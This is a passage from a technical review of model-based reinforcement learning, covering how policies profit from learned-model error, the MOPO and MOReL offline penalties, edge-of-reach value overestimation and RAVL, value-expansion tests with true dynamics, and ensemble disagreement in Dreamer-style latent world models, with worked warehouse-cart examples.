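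None of Kieto's measurements inside the model revealed the collapse. In one of the runs, simulated reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. Kills and deaths in real games had much higher correlations with real wins, at 0.84 and 0.82. Kieto suggests that recording such behaviour in a few real games per update could replace most of the games used for selection.

The second remedy was an anchor, a penalty for choosing actions differently from the best policy so far. A new policy became the anchor only if it won at least nine more games out of 300 than the old one on fresh seeds. In a separate test with one run per setting, the anchor prevented the collapse, while removing the penalty for deaths only delayed it by about ten updates. With both changes and continuous retraining, the real win rate rose from 53% to 70%. The 9.2-point gain came from the retrained model alone, but Kieto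 could not tell how much of the remaining improvement came from the anchor, further retraining or extra computing power.

The repaired model still predicted only 42% of the real number of hero deaths and 17% of the stuns. The policy died 3.3 times for every kill and rarely used stuns to set up kills. Kieto infers that the policy inherited the model's weaknesses, but concedes that an earlier version already played much the same way. Matching totals can also hide errors. In a test over shorter stretches of play, the model predicted almost the right number of tower falls (1.06 times the real figure), but only a third of them matched the timing of a real fall.

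### What rollout length explains

Long rollouts make it easier for a policy to gain from simulator error, because small errors can carry it into states where the model is wrong, and a favourable error can raise the simulated score over more steps. But Kieto's frozen-model comparison kept the rollout length at 1,400 ticks, and changing only the model still changed the result in the real environment. The model's accuracy in the states the policy learns to reach matters more than rollout length. Short branches from real states help by keeping the policy near the data. MBPO also retrains its model on the current policy's experience, so we cannot attribute its good result on Hopper to short rollouts alone.

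Ni, Derman and colleagues provide further evidence against a fixed limit on rollout length in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). They trained policies from recorded data only and stopped each rollout when the models in the ensemble disagreed more than they did anywhere in that data. Rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. A stricter threshold ended them much sooner, and the average score on twelve locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the policy then depended on inflated value estimates. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also reports better results from longer rollouts, within the range tested, for robot policies trained in a learned model.

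None of these experiments isolates the effect of rollout length on the gap between simulated and real returns. Janner and colleagues varied the length but compared returns in detail for only one trained Hopper policy, and when Kieto lengthened the episodes, the reward changed too. A direct test would train the same starting policy in one frozen model at several rollout lengths, then measure each resulting policy's simulated and real returns over the full task.

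## Subtracting estimated model error: the offline methods MOPO and MOReL

Janner's team and Kieto could collect fresh data from the real environment whenever their models went wrong, but some developers cannot. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but no permission to let a half-trained policy choose doses. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded data, with no new interaction, so the model's errors remain throughout training.

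In 2020, two groups proposed penalising the agent for those errors. MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), from Yu and colleagues, subtracts an estimate of the model's error from the reward at every simulated step. *MOReL*, from Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, instead ends the rollout with a lasting penalty once the estimate passes a threshold. Both methods give each policy a second, lower score, the penalised return. An auditor could calculate the difference between the two scores without any real runs, but that difference is not necessarily the part of the simulated return that comes from model error.

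### Networks that disagree

Both methods estimate model error with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. For each state and action, a network outputs a bell curve for every number in the next state, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded next states as probable as possible under these curves. This heavily penalizes a narrow curve in the wrong place and slightly penalizes a needlessly wide one, so σ settles near the typical size of the network's errors on the data.

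The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Their predictions converge where data are plentiful, but still depend on the starting weights where data are scarce. MOPO trains seven networks and simulates with the five that do best on 1,000 held-out transitions. MOReL trains four, and only the means they predict vary with the state.

Suppose three networks predict how far along the next aisle the warehouse cart will be after a fast corner. Their means are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.5 metres, and their standard deviations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres. Researchers have turned such outputs into an error estimate in several ways:

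| Measure | Formula | Value (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | maxᵢ σᵢ | 0.40 |
| Spread of the means | standard deviation of the μᵢ | 0.62 |
| Largest pairwise distance (MOReL) | maxᵢⱼ of the distance between μᵢ and μⱼ | 1.50 |
| Combined standard deviation | √(mean of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ) | 0.69 |

These measures respond differently to randomness in the environment. If an oil patch makes the cart slide half a metre on half of its trips, and the logs contain thousands of those trips, every network learns the same wide curve, so σ is large but the means agree. At a corner that no logged trip took, the means may differ widely even if each σ is small. That disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data.

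Only epistemic uncertainty should lower a simulated score. If the model has the right probabilities for a slide on the oil patch, that step adds nothing to the return gap. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the spread of predictions across networks. The networks' predictions of a random outcome converge during training, so the spread shrinks even in a noisy environment.

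MOPO's measure would keep penalizing the cart for the oil patch. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) therefore labels it "max aleatoric", where "aleatoric" is the technical word for uncertainty due to randomness. Yu and colleagues meant it to capture both kinds of uncertainty. The simulated robots in their main tests have deterministic physics, so a large σ can only come from the network's difficulty in predicting, which probably helps explain why the measure works there.

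### MOPO's lower bound

The derivation starts from the step-by-step identity for the return gap. If the model's rewards are correct, the error at each step is γ times the difference between the average real value V of the predicted next states and the average for the true next states. V is unknown, but if rewards are at most r_max in absolute value, then V is at most r_max/(1−γ) in absolute value. The two averages can therefore differ by at most r_max/(1−γ) times the total absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

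Another bound is available in a deterministic environment if V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. The two values then differ by at most L times the distance between the predicted and true next states. Yu and colleagues prefer the first bound because L is usually impossible to verify. Below, c stands for whichever factor applies and d(s, a) for the matching measure of model error.

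Now suppose that an estimate u(s, a) is at least as large as d(s, a) for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such an estimate admissible. Each step error is then at most λ·u(s, a), with λ = γc. Since the real return R equals the simulated return minus the gap, it follows that

R ≥ expected value of [r(s₀, a₀) − λ·u(s₀, a₀)] + γ·[r(s₁, a₁) − λ·u(s₁, a₁)] + …

where the states are those the policy visits inside the model. The right-hand side is the penalised return, and it requires nothing from the real environment. If the rewards are learned too, u must also cover their errors.

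The bound also limits how far the trained policy's real return can fall below that of any other policy. Let U be the discounted sum of u over a policy's simulated rollouts. The trained policy's real return is at least its penalised return, which is at least any other policy's penalised return because training maximised it. The other policy's penalised return is its simulated return minus λU, and its simulated return is at least its real return minus λU. The trained policy's real return is therefore at least the other policy's real return minus 2λ times the other policy's U. The policy that collected the data should have a small U, so the trained policy's real return should not be much lower than that policy's.

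All of this depends on an admissible u, which Yu and colleagues did not have. They instead used the largest predicted standard deviation, which they acknowledge lacks theoretical guarantees, and tuned λ. For most datasets they tried λ at 1 and 5 and rollouts of 1 and 5 steps, then reported the combination with the best final performance, so real returns helped set the size of a penalty meant to replace them.

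### MOReL's artificial dead end

Kidambi and colleagues divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's next-state probabilities are guaranteed to be within a distance α of the truth. A pair without this guarantee counts as unknown, even if the model happens to be perfectly accurate for it. If the agent's current state and action form an unknown pair, the agent moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it loses κ points at every step.

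Their theorem takes κ equal to the largest possible reward, R_max. If the model also starts its rollouts from the right distribution of states, the penalised return exceeds the real return by at most

2γ·R_max·α/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and α = 0.01, this allowance is 198. The best and worst possible returns differ by only 200, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing unless α is much smaller.

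The penalised return can also be far below the real return. The shortfall can be as large as the same allowance plus a second term, which is 2·R_max/(1−γ) discounted by the time the policy takes to reach its first unknown pair on the real floor. If that happens at step 10, the second term can be as large as 181. A policy that soon leaves the known region can therefore have a very low penalised return however well it works.

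The practical version of MOReL classifies a state-action pair as unknown if the largest pairwise distance between the networks' means exceeds a tuned threshold. Lu and colleagues found that the published code lacks the HALT state described in the paper and that its penalty also appears to be significantly different.

### Five steps under both rules

In one simulated rollout, the cart delivers three parcels and takes a fast, wet corner at step 3. To keep the sums simple, this example ignores discounting, uses the same error estimate for both methods, and stops after five steps. MOPO uses λ = 4. MOReL uses a threshold of 1 and a penalty of κ = 5.

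| Step | Reward | Error estimate u | MOPO's reward | MOReL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 3 (wet corner) | 0 | 1.5 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 8.0 | −5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 9.2 | −5 |
| Total | 30 | 2.5 | 20 | 0 |

MOPO deducts 10 points and MOReL deducts 30. If the real cart rounds the corner without skidding and delivers all three parcels, the gap is zero, and both methods have deducted points for an error that never happened. If it instead skids into a shelf and delivers nothing more, its real return is 10 and the gap is 20. MOReL's deduction covers this gap, but MOPO's penalised return of 20 is above the real return, which the bound was supposed to rule out. MOPO would have needed a λ of at least 8 to cover the gap.

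MOReL's deduction also grows with κ and with the number of steps left after the corner, neither of which depends on how wrong the model is about the corner. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer rule because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Lu and colleagues support this with simulated rollouts in which the error jumped for a few steps and then fell back. They suggest penalizing those steps without ending the rollout.

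### Reading the deduction as simulator error

In MOPO, the penalised return is the simulated return minus λU. If u is admissible, λU is an upper bound on the policy's return gap. The error-driven gain is the growth of that gap during training. Subtracting the early policy's λU from the later policy's does not give a bound on this gain.

In the warehouse example from the first section, the gap grew from 5 to 33 while the simulated return rose by 40. If both policies have a deduction of 45, both bounds hold, but the difference between the deductions is zero.

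A valid bound must assume the most negative possible early gap, since the model may have underestimated the early policy's return. If the early deduction is 10 and the later one is 45, the error-driven gain can be as large as 55, so the cart may not have improved at all. The auditor can get a tighter bound if the early policy produced the logs, because the logs contain its real return. Once the early gap is known to be 5, the error-driven gain is at most 40, so the cart cannot have got worse, and its true surviving gain was 12.

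These bounds hold only if λ is as large as the theory requires, but developers choose λ based on the performance it produces. Suppose training can find two policies. The fast one is the later policy above, with a simulated return of 95, a real return of 62 and U = 10. The careful one has a simulated return of 70, a real return of 66 and U = 2.

| λ | Penalised return, fast | Penalised return, careful | Training picks | Deduction | True gap |
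|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 68 | fast | 10 | 33 |
| 3 | 65 | 64 | fast | 30 | 33 |
| 4 | 55 | 62 | careful | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | −5 | 50 | careful | 20 | 4 |

The deduction triples between λ = 1 and λ = 3, although the policy, the model and the warehouse floor are unchanged. It drops at λ = 4 because training switches to the careful policy, and then it rises again. The penalty does help training, since the real return rises from 62 to 66. But the deduction doesn't equal the gap at any setting, and at the two lower settings it is smaller than the gap.

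A very large λ can also suppress real improvement. Ni and colleagues set up a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the recorded data came only from that machine. Their ensemble was about ten times more uncertain about the second machine. With a large enough λ, the agent always played the first, even in tests where the second paid more.

The deduction has no sign either. MOPO would report a positive amount of "error" even for a policy that the model underrates.

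An auditor who has the ensemble can recompute the deduction for any λ in minutes, then test the assumption behind it with a few real runs. If the penalised return is clearly higher than the average real return, u was not admissible at that λ. A lower penalised return is only weak evidence that u was admissible, because a large enough λ will push the penalised return below the real return of almost any policy.

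### The benchmark results of 2020

Both groups tested their methods on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert gets 100. Across twelve datasets, MOPO averaged 37, while MBPO, the short-rollout method to which it adds a penalty, averaged 24. MOPO scored higher than MBPO on eleven datasets. On the other, which mixed expert and mediocre recordings of a hopping robot, MOPO scored 24 and MBPO scored 56, while simple imitation of the recordings scored 112.

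MOReL averaged 64, but this doesn't show that a hard stop is better than a gradual penalty. Lu and colleagues point out that Kidambi and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a later version of the datasets, which had better recordings of the hopping robot. Lu and colleagues also raised MOPO's average from 34 in their own runs to 65 by tuning its settings for each dataset.

Higher scores don't show that a penalty measures model error. In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, a simulated runner had to learn to jump from recordings of running. Its average return was 4,017 with the usual penalty and 3,819 with a penalty equal to the model's true error. On another dataset for the same robot, removing the penalty barely changed the average (6,409 without it, 6,406 with it), though results varied more between training runs. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem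 in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such penalties mainly counteract a fault in the value estimates. Their evidence is that the methods fail even with a perfect model.

Kidambi and colleagues plotted the penalised and real returns of simulated robots over the course of training, which is the comparison that matters most to an auditor. The penalised return never rose substantially above the real one. Without the penalty, the real return of some robots collapsed after a few hundred updates. These results are good evidence that the lower bound can hold in practice, but weaker evidence that it would hold without real trials, because the team also used runs in the real environment to choose its settings.

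### Penalties compared with the true error

Lu and colleagues tested the error estimates directly. They trained policies in the learned model without any penalty and compared each policy's simulated and real returns. They took the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most, ran them in the model, and recorded every penalty at every step. Then they set the real environment to each imagined state, took the same action, and measured how far the true next state was from the predicted one.

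This reset test was possible because the "real" robots were simulated in a physics program that can start from almost any state. Lu and colleagues still had to clip some imagined states whose values were too extreme for the program to handle.

The table gives rank correlations between each penalty and the squared prediction error. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the steps in exactly the order of their error, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The columns for other recordings come from an easier test, in which the model predicts data that other policies collected.

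| Penalty | Runner, other recordings | Runner, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

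The first three penalties perform similarly, and the combined standard deviation is slightly better than the measures in MOPO and MOReL. The last two, which other researchers designed for different settings, are nearly useless on the runner. Even the good penalties do noticeably worse there on policies that exploit the model, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

MOReL needs to flag the steps with very large errors, which is slightly different from setting a penalty. If we pick one step at random from the worst 1% and one from the rest, the better penalties give the worse step the higher value about 93% of the time. But because such steps are rare, only about a quarter of the flagged steps, averaged over possible thresholds, belong to the worst 1%.

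The penalties detected wrong predictions better than they detected unfamiliar states. In one hopper rollout, the model made a bad prediction close to the recorded data and good predictions far from it. This supports penalising estimated error rather than distance from the data, since a policy may improve by visiting new states that the model predicts well.

Two limits remain even where the ranking is good. Lu and colleagues measured errors in the predicted state, but the return gap depends on how much an error changes the value of that state. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the penalties. Multiplying every penalty by a thousand would leave all the figures in the table unchanged but make the deduction a thousand times larger.

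The best values of λ confirm that the scale is arbitrary. In the search by Lu and colleagues, they ranged from 0.21 to 39. Some of this range comes from different penalties and different numbers of networks, but for the combined standard deviation alone, the best λ was 0.99 on one dataset and 37 on another. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues adjusted λ automatically until the average deduction per step on the recorded data was 1. This worked well for training, with an average score of 49, but it fixed the average deduction on the recorded data at 1 point per step, however accurate the model was.

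### Attempts to calibrate the penalty

An error estimate is calibrated when its size matches the size of the real error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this for a published model of a four-legged robot, in which the disagreement among five predictors serves as a penalty like MOPO's. The disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step forecasts. If it also had the right scale, about 68% of errors would be smaller than one standard deviation, but only 4.6% were.

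Part of the cause was that, after every step, the code gave all five predictors the average of their predictions as the next input, so their differences could not accumulate. When Singh let each one continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The five also shared most of one network, which limits the ways their predictions can differ.

The long-forecast figure overstates the problem for MOPO's bound, which needs only the error of a single step from each simulated state. One-step errors were also larger than the disagreement implied, but a larger λ can make up for a constant factor. No single λ can correct a shortfall that grows with the length of the forecast. Singh therefore fitted a separate correction for each length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on a tenth. With the correction, the right share of errors fell within one standard deviation but too few fell within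 two, so it still underestimated unusually large errors. The evidence covers one robot, one gait and ten 20-second episodes, and Singh trained no policy, so we don't know how much the miscalibration would harm a policy's performance.

*UNIQ* (2026) also starts from the observation that the scale of disagreement depends on the task. It corrects the scale with conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to find how much an uncertainty estimate must be enlarged to cover a chosen share of the errors. *UNIQ* applies this to value estimates in a method without a learned model, so it does not supply the admissible u that MOPO lacks. A conformal correction for MOPO might not keep the usual guarantee, which covers new cases that resemble the held-out ones, because a policy that trains in a model moves away from the recorded data.

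Most recent work keeps the older estimates and changes how it uses them. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still estimates model error by the largest predicted standard deviation. Because the penalty needs careful tuning, it trains a set of policies with different degrees of pessimism and chooses among them at each state once real interaction begins. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a new kind of model and keeps MOReL's dead end, but gives the final state a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a single framework in which developers can combine MOPO's penalty with MOReL's early stop.

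Other methods do not subtract a penalty. Ni and colleagues keep only the rollout cut-off described earlier, and across 33 datasets their method performs about as well as the leading methods that penalise uncertainty. Liu and colleagues discard simulated rollouts in which too many steps show unusually high disagreement. During exploration, they add disagreement to the reward so that the agent seeks out situations where the model needs more data. A cut-off needs only a sensible threshold and a good ranking, which ensembles have been shown to provide. But it gives the auditor no penalised return to compare with the simulated one.

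## Replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones

MOPO and MOReL penalise estimated model error on the assumption that this error makes unpenalised training fail. A substitution test can check that assumption by repeating the same training procedure with rollouts from the true dynamics instead of the learned model. Dynamics error cannot explain any failure that remains.

The test requires the training code and a copy of the real environment that can start from any recorded state. Such a copy is easy to get for simulated robots but impossible to get for hospital patients.

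### Perfect dynamics, worse policies

Sims and colleagues ran it on nine D4RL datasets, with six training runs on each. Their main comparison was with MOBILE, then the best-scoring method that penalises disagreement within an ensemble. Their rollouts lasted one or five steps from a recorded state.

With the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalty is zero at every step. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE then reduce to the same procedure, so one set of runs tests all three. The last two columns of the table show results for RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

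| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Runner, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Runner, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
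| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With true dynamics, MOBILE's average fell from 97 to 39. Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure, which fits the five datasets with scores below 20. The runner lost little or nothing on two of its three datasets. (Its 72.2 on the medium recordings may be a misprint, since they list the fall as 7%, which would put the score near 69.)

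The swap removed the penalty along with the dynamics error. The result therefore shows that the penalty had been preventing a failure that can occur without any dynamics error, not that accurate dynamics are harmful. A cleaner test would use the true dynamics to generate the states but keep the ensemble to calculate the penalty. Sims and colleagues came closer to this by blending the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed on one walker dataset as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they retuned the penalty's weight, trying values up to 200.

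### Values that no update corrects

The cause is how the algorithm learns its value estimates. It stores each simulated step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, then moves its estimate for the first state and action towards the reward plus γ times its current estimate for the next state. Within a rollout, the last state appears only as a next state, so that rollout doesn't correct its estimate. This is usually harmless, because another rollout starts from that state or reaches it before its own last step, and corrects the estimate then.

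Some states, however, are so far from the recorded data that no policy can reach them before the last step. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The algorithm never updates the values of these states, but uses them to update the values of other states.

Suppose the warehouse cart earns one point for every step it waits at a loading bay, position 0, and nothing elsewhere. It can wait or move one position along a corridor. All recorded states are at position 0, rollouts last two steps, the model is perfect, and γ = 0.9. Waiting at the bay forever is worth 10. From position 2, the cart's best option is to drive back and wait there, which is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, but the untrained value network happens to estimate 20 for that position.

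A rollout that drives forward twice produces two stored steps, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. The second sets the value of driving forward from position 1 at 0.9 × 20 = 18. The first then sets the value of leaving the bay at 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. Since 16.2 is more than 10, the cart leaves, and on the real floor this takes it away from its only source of reward. No rollout takes a step from position 2, so no update corrects the 20.

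The error at position 2 was 11.9, and 9.6 of it (0.81 × 11.9) reached position 0. In general, an error ε in the last state's value adds γᵏ⁻ᵗ·ε to the estimate for the state t steps into a k-step rollout. With γ = 0.99 and five-step rollouts, about 95% of the error reaches the first state's estimate. Underestimates do less damage than overestimates, because the policy chooses the actions with the highest estimates.

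If the algorithm kept its values in a table, the estimate at position 2 would stay at 20. A neural network uses the same weights for every position, so raising the estimate at position 1 can also raise the one at position 2. If the network always values position 2 at 20% more than position 1, its estimate for position 2 rises from 20 to 21.6, then to 23.3, and keeps growing without limit.

### Evidence for the mechanism

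Sims and colleagues reproduced this growth in a simple environment where the agent moves around a plane. They used the true dynamics but cut the rollouts from 30 steps to 10. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began heading for places it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance had collapsed. Training succeeded when they replaced the value estimates at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, with the correct values. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in this environment.

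The evidence from the simulated robots is less direct. Without a penalty, training in the learned model pushed value estimates above 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that high would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the model's rewards averaged between 2 and 5 and were no higher than the true ones (both averaged 3.96 on one walker dataset). Exaggerated rewards therefore cannot explain the inflated estimates. There could still have been a modest amount of model exploitation, because averages over short rollouts might not reveal it and its effect would be too small to detect beside such a large error.

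### RAVL: doubting the values instead of the model

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) drops the penalty on the dynamics. It trains ten value networks, or thirty on one dataset, and updates each using the lowest of their estimates of the next state's value. Their estimates are similar where the data correct them, but at edge-of-reach states they depend on the networks' starting weights, so the lowest is usually well below the average. An extra training term keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

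RAVL averaged about the same with the true dynamics (96) as with the learned ones (94). However, Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of RAVL's extra term for the true dynamics, and MOBILE has no equivalent adjustment once its penalty is zero. On all twelve datasets with learned dynamics, RAVL averaged 77, MOBILE 80 and MOPO 70. A method that ignores dynamics error can therefore nearly match the best method that penalises it, at least on this benchmark.

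Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties work mainly by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high at edge-of-reach states. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value networks was 0.27, 0.43 and 0.49 on three datasets. These modest correlations support the explanation but are not strong enough to settle it.

They also note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, which leaves little dynamics error to correct. In harder environments, both problems may matter. On a benchmark where the agent sees only images, they added RAVL to an existing agent and found that keeping the uncertainty penalty worked better than removing it. The average score rose only from 35.5 to 37.6, with large variation between runs.

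### Perfect dynamics with small gains

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, made the same substitution in value expansion, a different kind of training, and saw no such collapse. The algorithm updates its value estimates only for states and actions from real experience. To do so, it uses the model to look H steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards, and bootstraps from the last predicted state. With H = 0 it becomes soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm.

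The experiments covered horizons of up to 30 steps on five control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to running, with nine training runs per setting. With true dynamics, final performance was at most about 20% higher than with either SAC or a learned model. Looking more than five steps ahead brought no further gain. On four simplified Atari games, even perfect predictions did not help.

The most likely reason is that there was little left to correct. The average target was nearly the same at every horizon, which means the value estimates were already good. Longer rollouts made the targets noisier, but noise did not limit the gains, since the pattern persisted with deterministic policies and when each target was averaged over 30 rollouts.

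A second version of the method improves the policy by differentiating through the whole rollout. Using the true dynamics did not raise its final performance, and long rollouts often lowered it. On the running robot, the gradients exploded from 3 steps onwards with the true dynamics and from 20 steps onwards with the learned dynamics.

The two studies differ mainly in whether the agent can test its mistakes. Palenicek and colleagues' agents kept acting in the real environment, where an agent that overrates a state tends to go there, receive less reward than it expected and lower its estimate. Sims and colleagues' agents had only fixed recordings and short rollouts, so they could not correct their estimates for states at the edge of what the rollouts reached. Using the true dynamics also removed the offline methods' penalty, which the value-expansion methods never had.

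Palenicek and colleagues left out methods that train on simulated steps as if they were real, arguing that these would obviously benefit from a perfect model. The offline results contradict this, and the benefit can be limited even when the agent interacts with the real environment. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil gave MBPO the true dynamics on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks. MBPO then learned on tasks where it had previously made no progress, but on four of the six it still did not consistently beat SAC.

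Part of the remaining problem may come from training too often on the same data. MBPO makes twenty updates for every real step, while SAC makes one. In runs with the learned model, periodically resetting the policy and value networks let MBPO outperform ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot. SAC with the same resets still did better on most tasks.

### Three numbers instead of two

An auditor can look for value error without retraining anything. Let V̂ be the average value estimate for the policy's starting states, S its simulated return over full-length rollouts, and R its real return. Then

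V̂ − R = (V̂ − S) + (S − R)

The first bracket is the value error and the second is the return gap. Suppose the cart's training log gives a value estimate of 120, full-length rollouts in the model average 70, and real trials average 62. The estimate is 58 points too high, with 50 points from value error and 8 from the model. An auditor who treated the estimate as a simulated return would attribute all 58 points to the model, and the engineers might spend months improving a simulator that accounts for only 8 of them.

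The auditor can compute the first bracket from the value network and the model, without real trials. The auditor must compute all three numbers with the same starting states and discount factor. SAC's value estimates include a bonus for random actions, which the auditor has to subtract before comparing the estimates with returns.

This kind of failure can occur without any return gap. When Sims and colleagues trained with the true dynamics, the simulated and real returns were the same by construction, so the gap was zero even for policies that had collapsed. Only the comparison with V̂ would have revealed the problem.

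The split shows which number is wrong for the finished policy, but not what went wrong in training. An inflated value estimate can lead the policy into states where the model is also wrong, and the resulting error then counts as return gap. Model errors can also distort value estimates. MBPO's value estimates sometimes fell to around −100 million with its learned model, and such underestimates were much milder with the true dynamics. On the humanoid stand-up task, the model predicted near-zero rewards, which pulled the value estimates down because simulated steps made up 95% of the training data and outweighed the few accurate rewards. Two variants of MBPO that filter out or penalise uncertain predictions also failed on this task, and succeeded only after Barkley and Fridovich-Keil made two changes together, rescaling the targets and having the model predict the next state directly.

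### Where to stop trusting the model

Longer rollouts reduce the weight of the value estimate. With γ = 0.99, the estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. Ni and colleagues used this to extend the analysis by Sims and colleagues, treating value overestimation as a separate problem from accumulating model error. The extended analysis explains why Ni and colleagues' own scores fell when a stricter threshold cut the rollouts short. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) starts from the same trade-off between the bootstrapping error that accumulates with short rollouts and the model error that accumulates with long ones.

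Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, choose the stopping point separately for each rollout. They modified DreamerV3, which trains its policy in a latent model, which predicts a compressed version of what the agent observes. DreamerV3's value targets normally draw on 14 predicted steps. In the modified version, two additional networks produce a warning signal along the rollout, and when the signal crosses a threshold, the algorithm stops there and bootstraps from the value estimate. Gupta and Lee stress that this shifts reliance from the model to the value estimate and does not remove error.

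Over ten training runs per task, the average return late in training rose from 653 to 790 on a running task and from 823 to 924 on a finger-turning task, and stayed at about 945 on a walking task. Adding the two networks produced some of the gain on the running task, since returns improved even when the networks' signal was not used to stop anything.

A lower value error is unlikely to explain the rest. Gupta and Lee's formula for the bias of a target includes the error of the value estimate but has no term for model error. With their settings, a constant error in the value estimate adds about 97% of its size to the target when all 14 steps count and about 98% when only six do, so stopping earlier barely changes this part of the bias. The benefit could come from less model error, less noise or the smaller weight that training gives to later steps, but Gupta and Lee did not measure these separately.

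## When ensemble disagreement misses the error: latent world models

The ensembles in MOPO and MOReL ranked prediction errors fairly well, but they only had to predict a short list of physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds. An agent that uses camera images often trains in a latent world model, which predicts a compressed code for each image instead of the image itself. Developers use ensemble disagreement as a sign of error in these models too. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works in Dreamer-type models and found that disagreement can fall while the robot's predicted behaviour drifts further from what the real robot would do.

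### Predicted states and corrected states

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, whose latent state consists of a recurrent state h, which carries memory between steps, and a code z for the current image. Suppose the warehouse cart steers by camera. At each step, one network updates h from the previous h, the previous z and the cart's action. A second network, the dynamics predictor, then predicts z from h alone, and this prediction is called the prior state. If a new image is available, an encoder combines it with h to produce a corrected z, the posterior state. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the run continues, and to reconstruct the image.

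During training, the model learns to reconstruct the images and rewards, and to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prior and posterior states, a measure of difference that is zero when two probability distributions are identical. When the agent practises, each prior state feeds the next prediction, and there are no new images to correct the errors. DreamerV3's practice rollouts start from recorded experience and run for 16 steps, after which a value estimate covers the remaining rewards.

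MOPO's model predicts the same physical quantities that the logs record, so an auditor can subtract one from the other. An auditor can't do this with a latent code, because its numbers don't correspond to those quantities. The network also produces both the prior state and the posterior state used as the prior's target, so a small difference between them doesn't prove that either is right.

### Fifty steps from a fallen robot

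Berger and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. They ran each task with five random seeds for a million environment steps per run. They used two versions of the latent model, one with continuous codes and one with categorical codes like DreamerV3's.

They trained an ensemble of five networks alongside each model to predict the next latent state. To measure the true error, they added a decoder that maps the latent state to the robot's physical state. They then ran the predicted actions in the physics simulator from the same starting point and compared body positions. Adding the decoder barely changed the agents' scores.

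Each rollout lasted 50 steps. The model received images for the first three and predicted the rest without them. Some rollouts started from a very familiar state, chosen for its closeness to its hundred nearest neighbours in the recorded data. Others started from positions that are physically possible but that a trained agent rarely meets. The cheetah was tripping over its front leg, the hopper was in free fall, and the walker was lying on its back. (The pole task had no unfamiliar start.)

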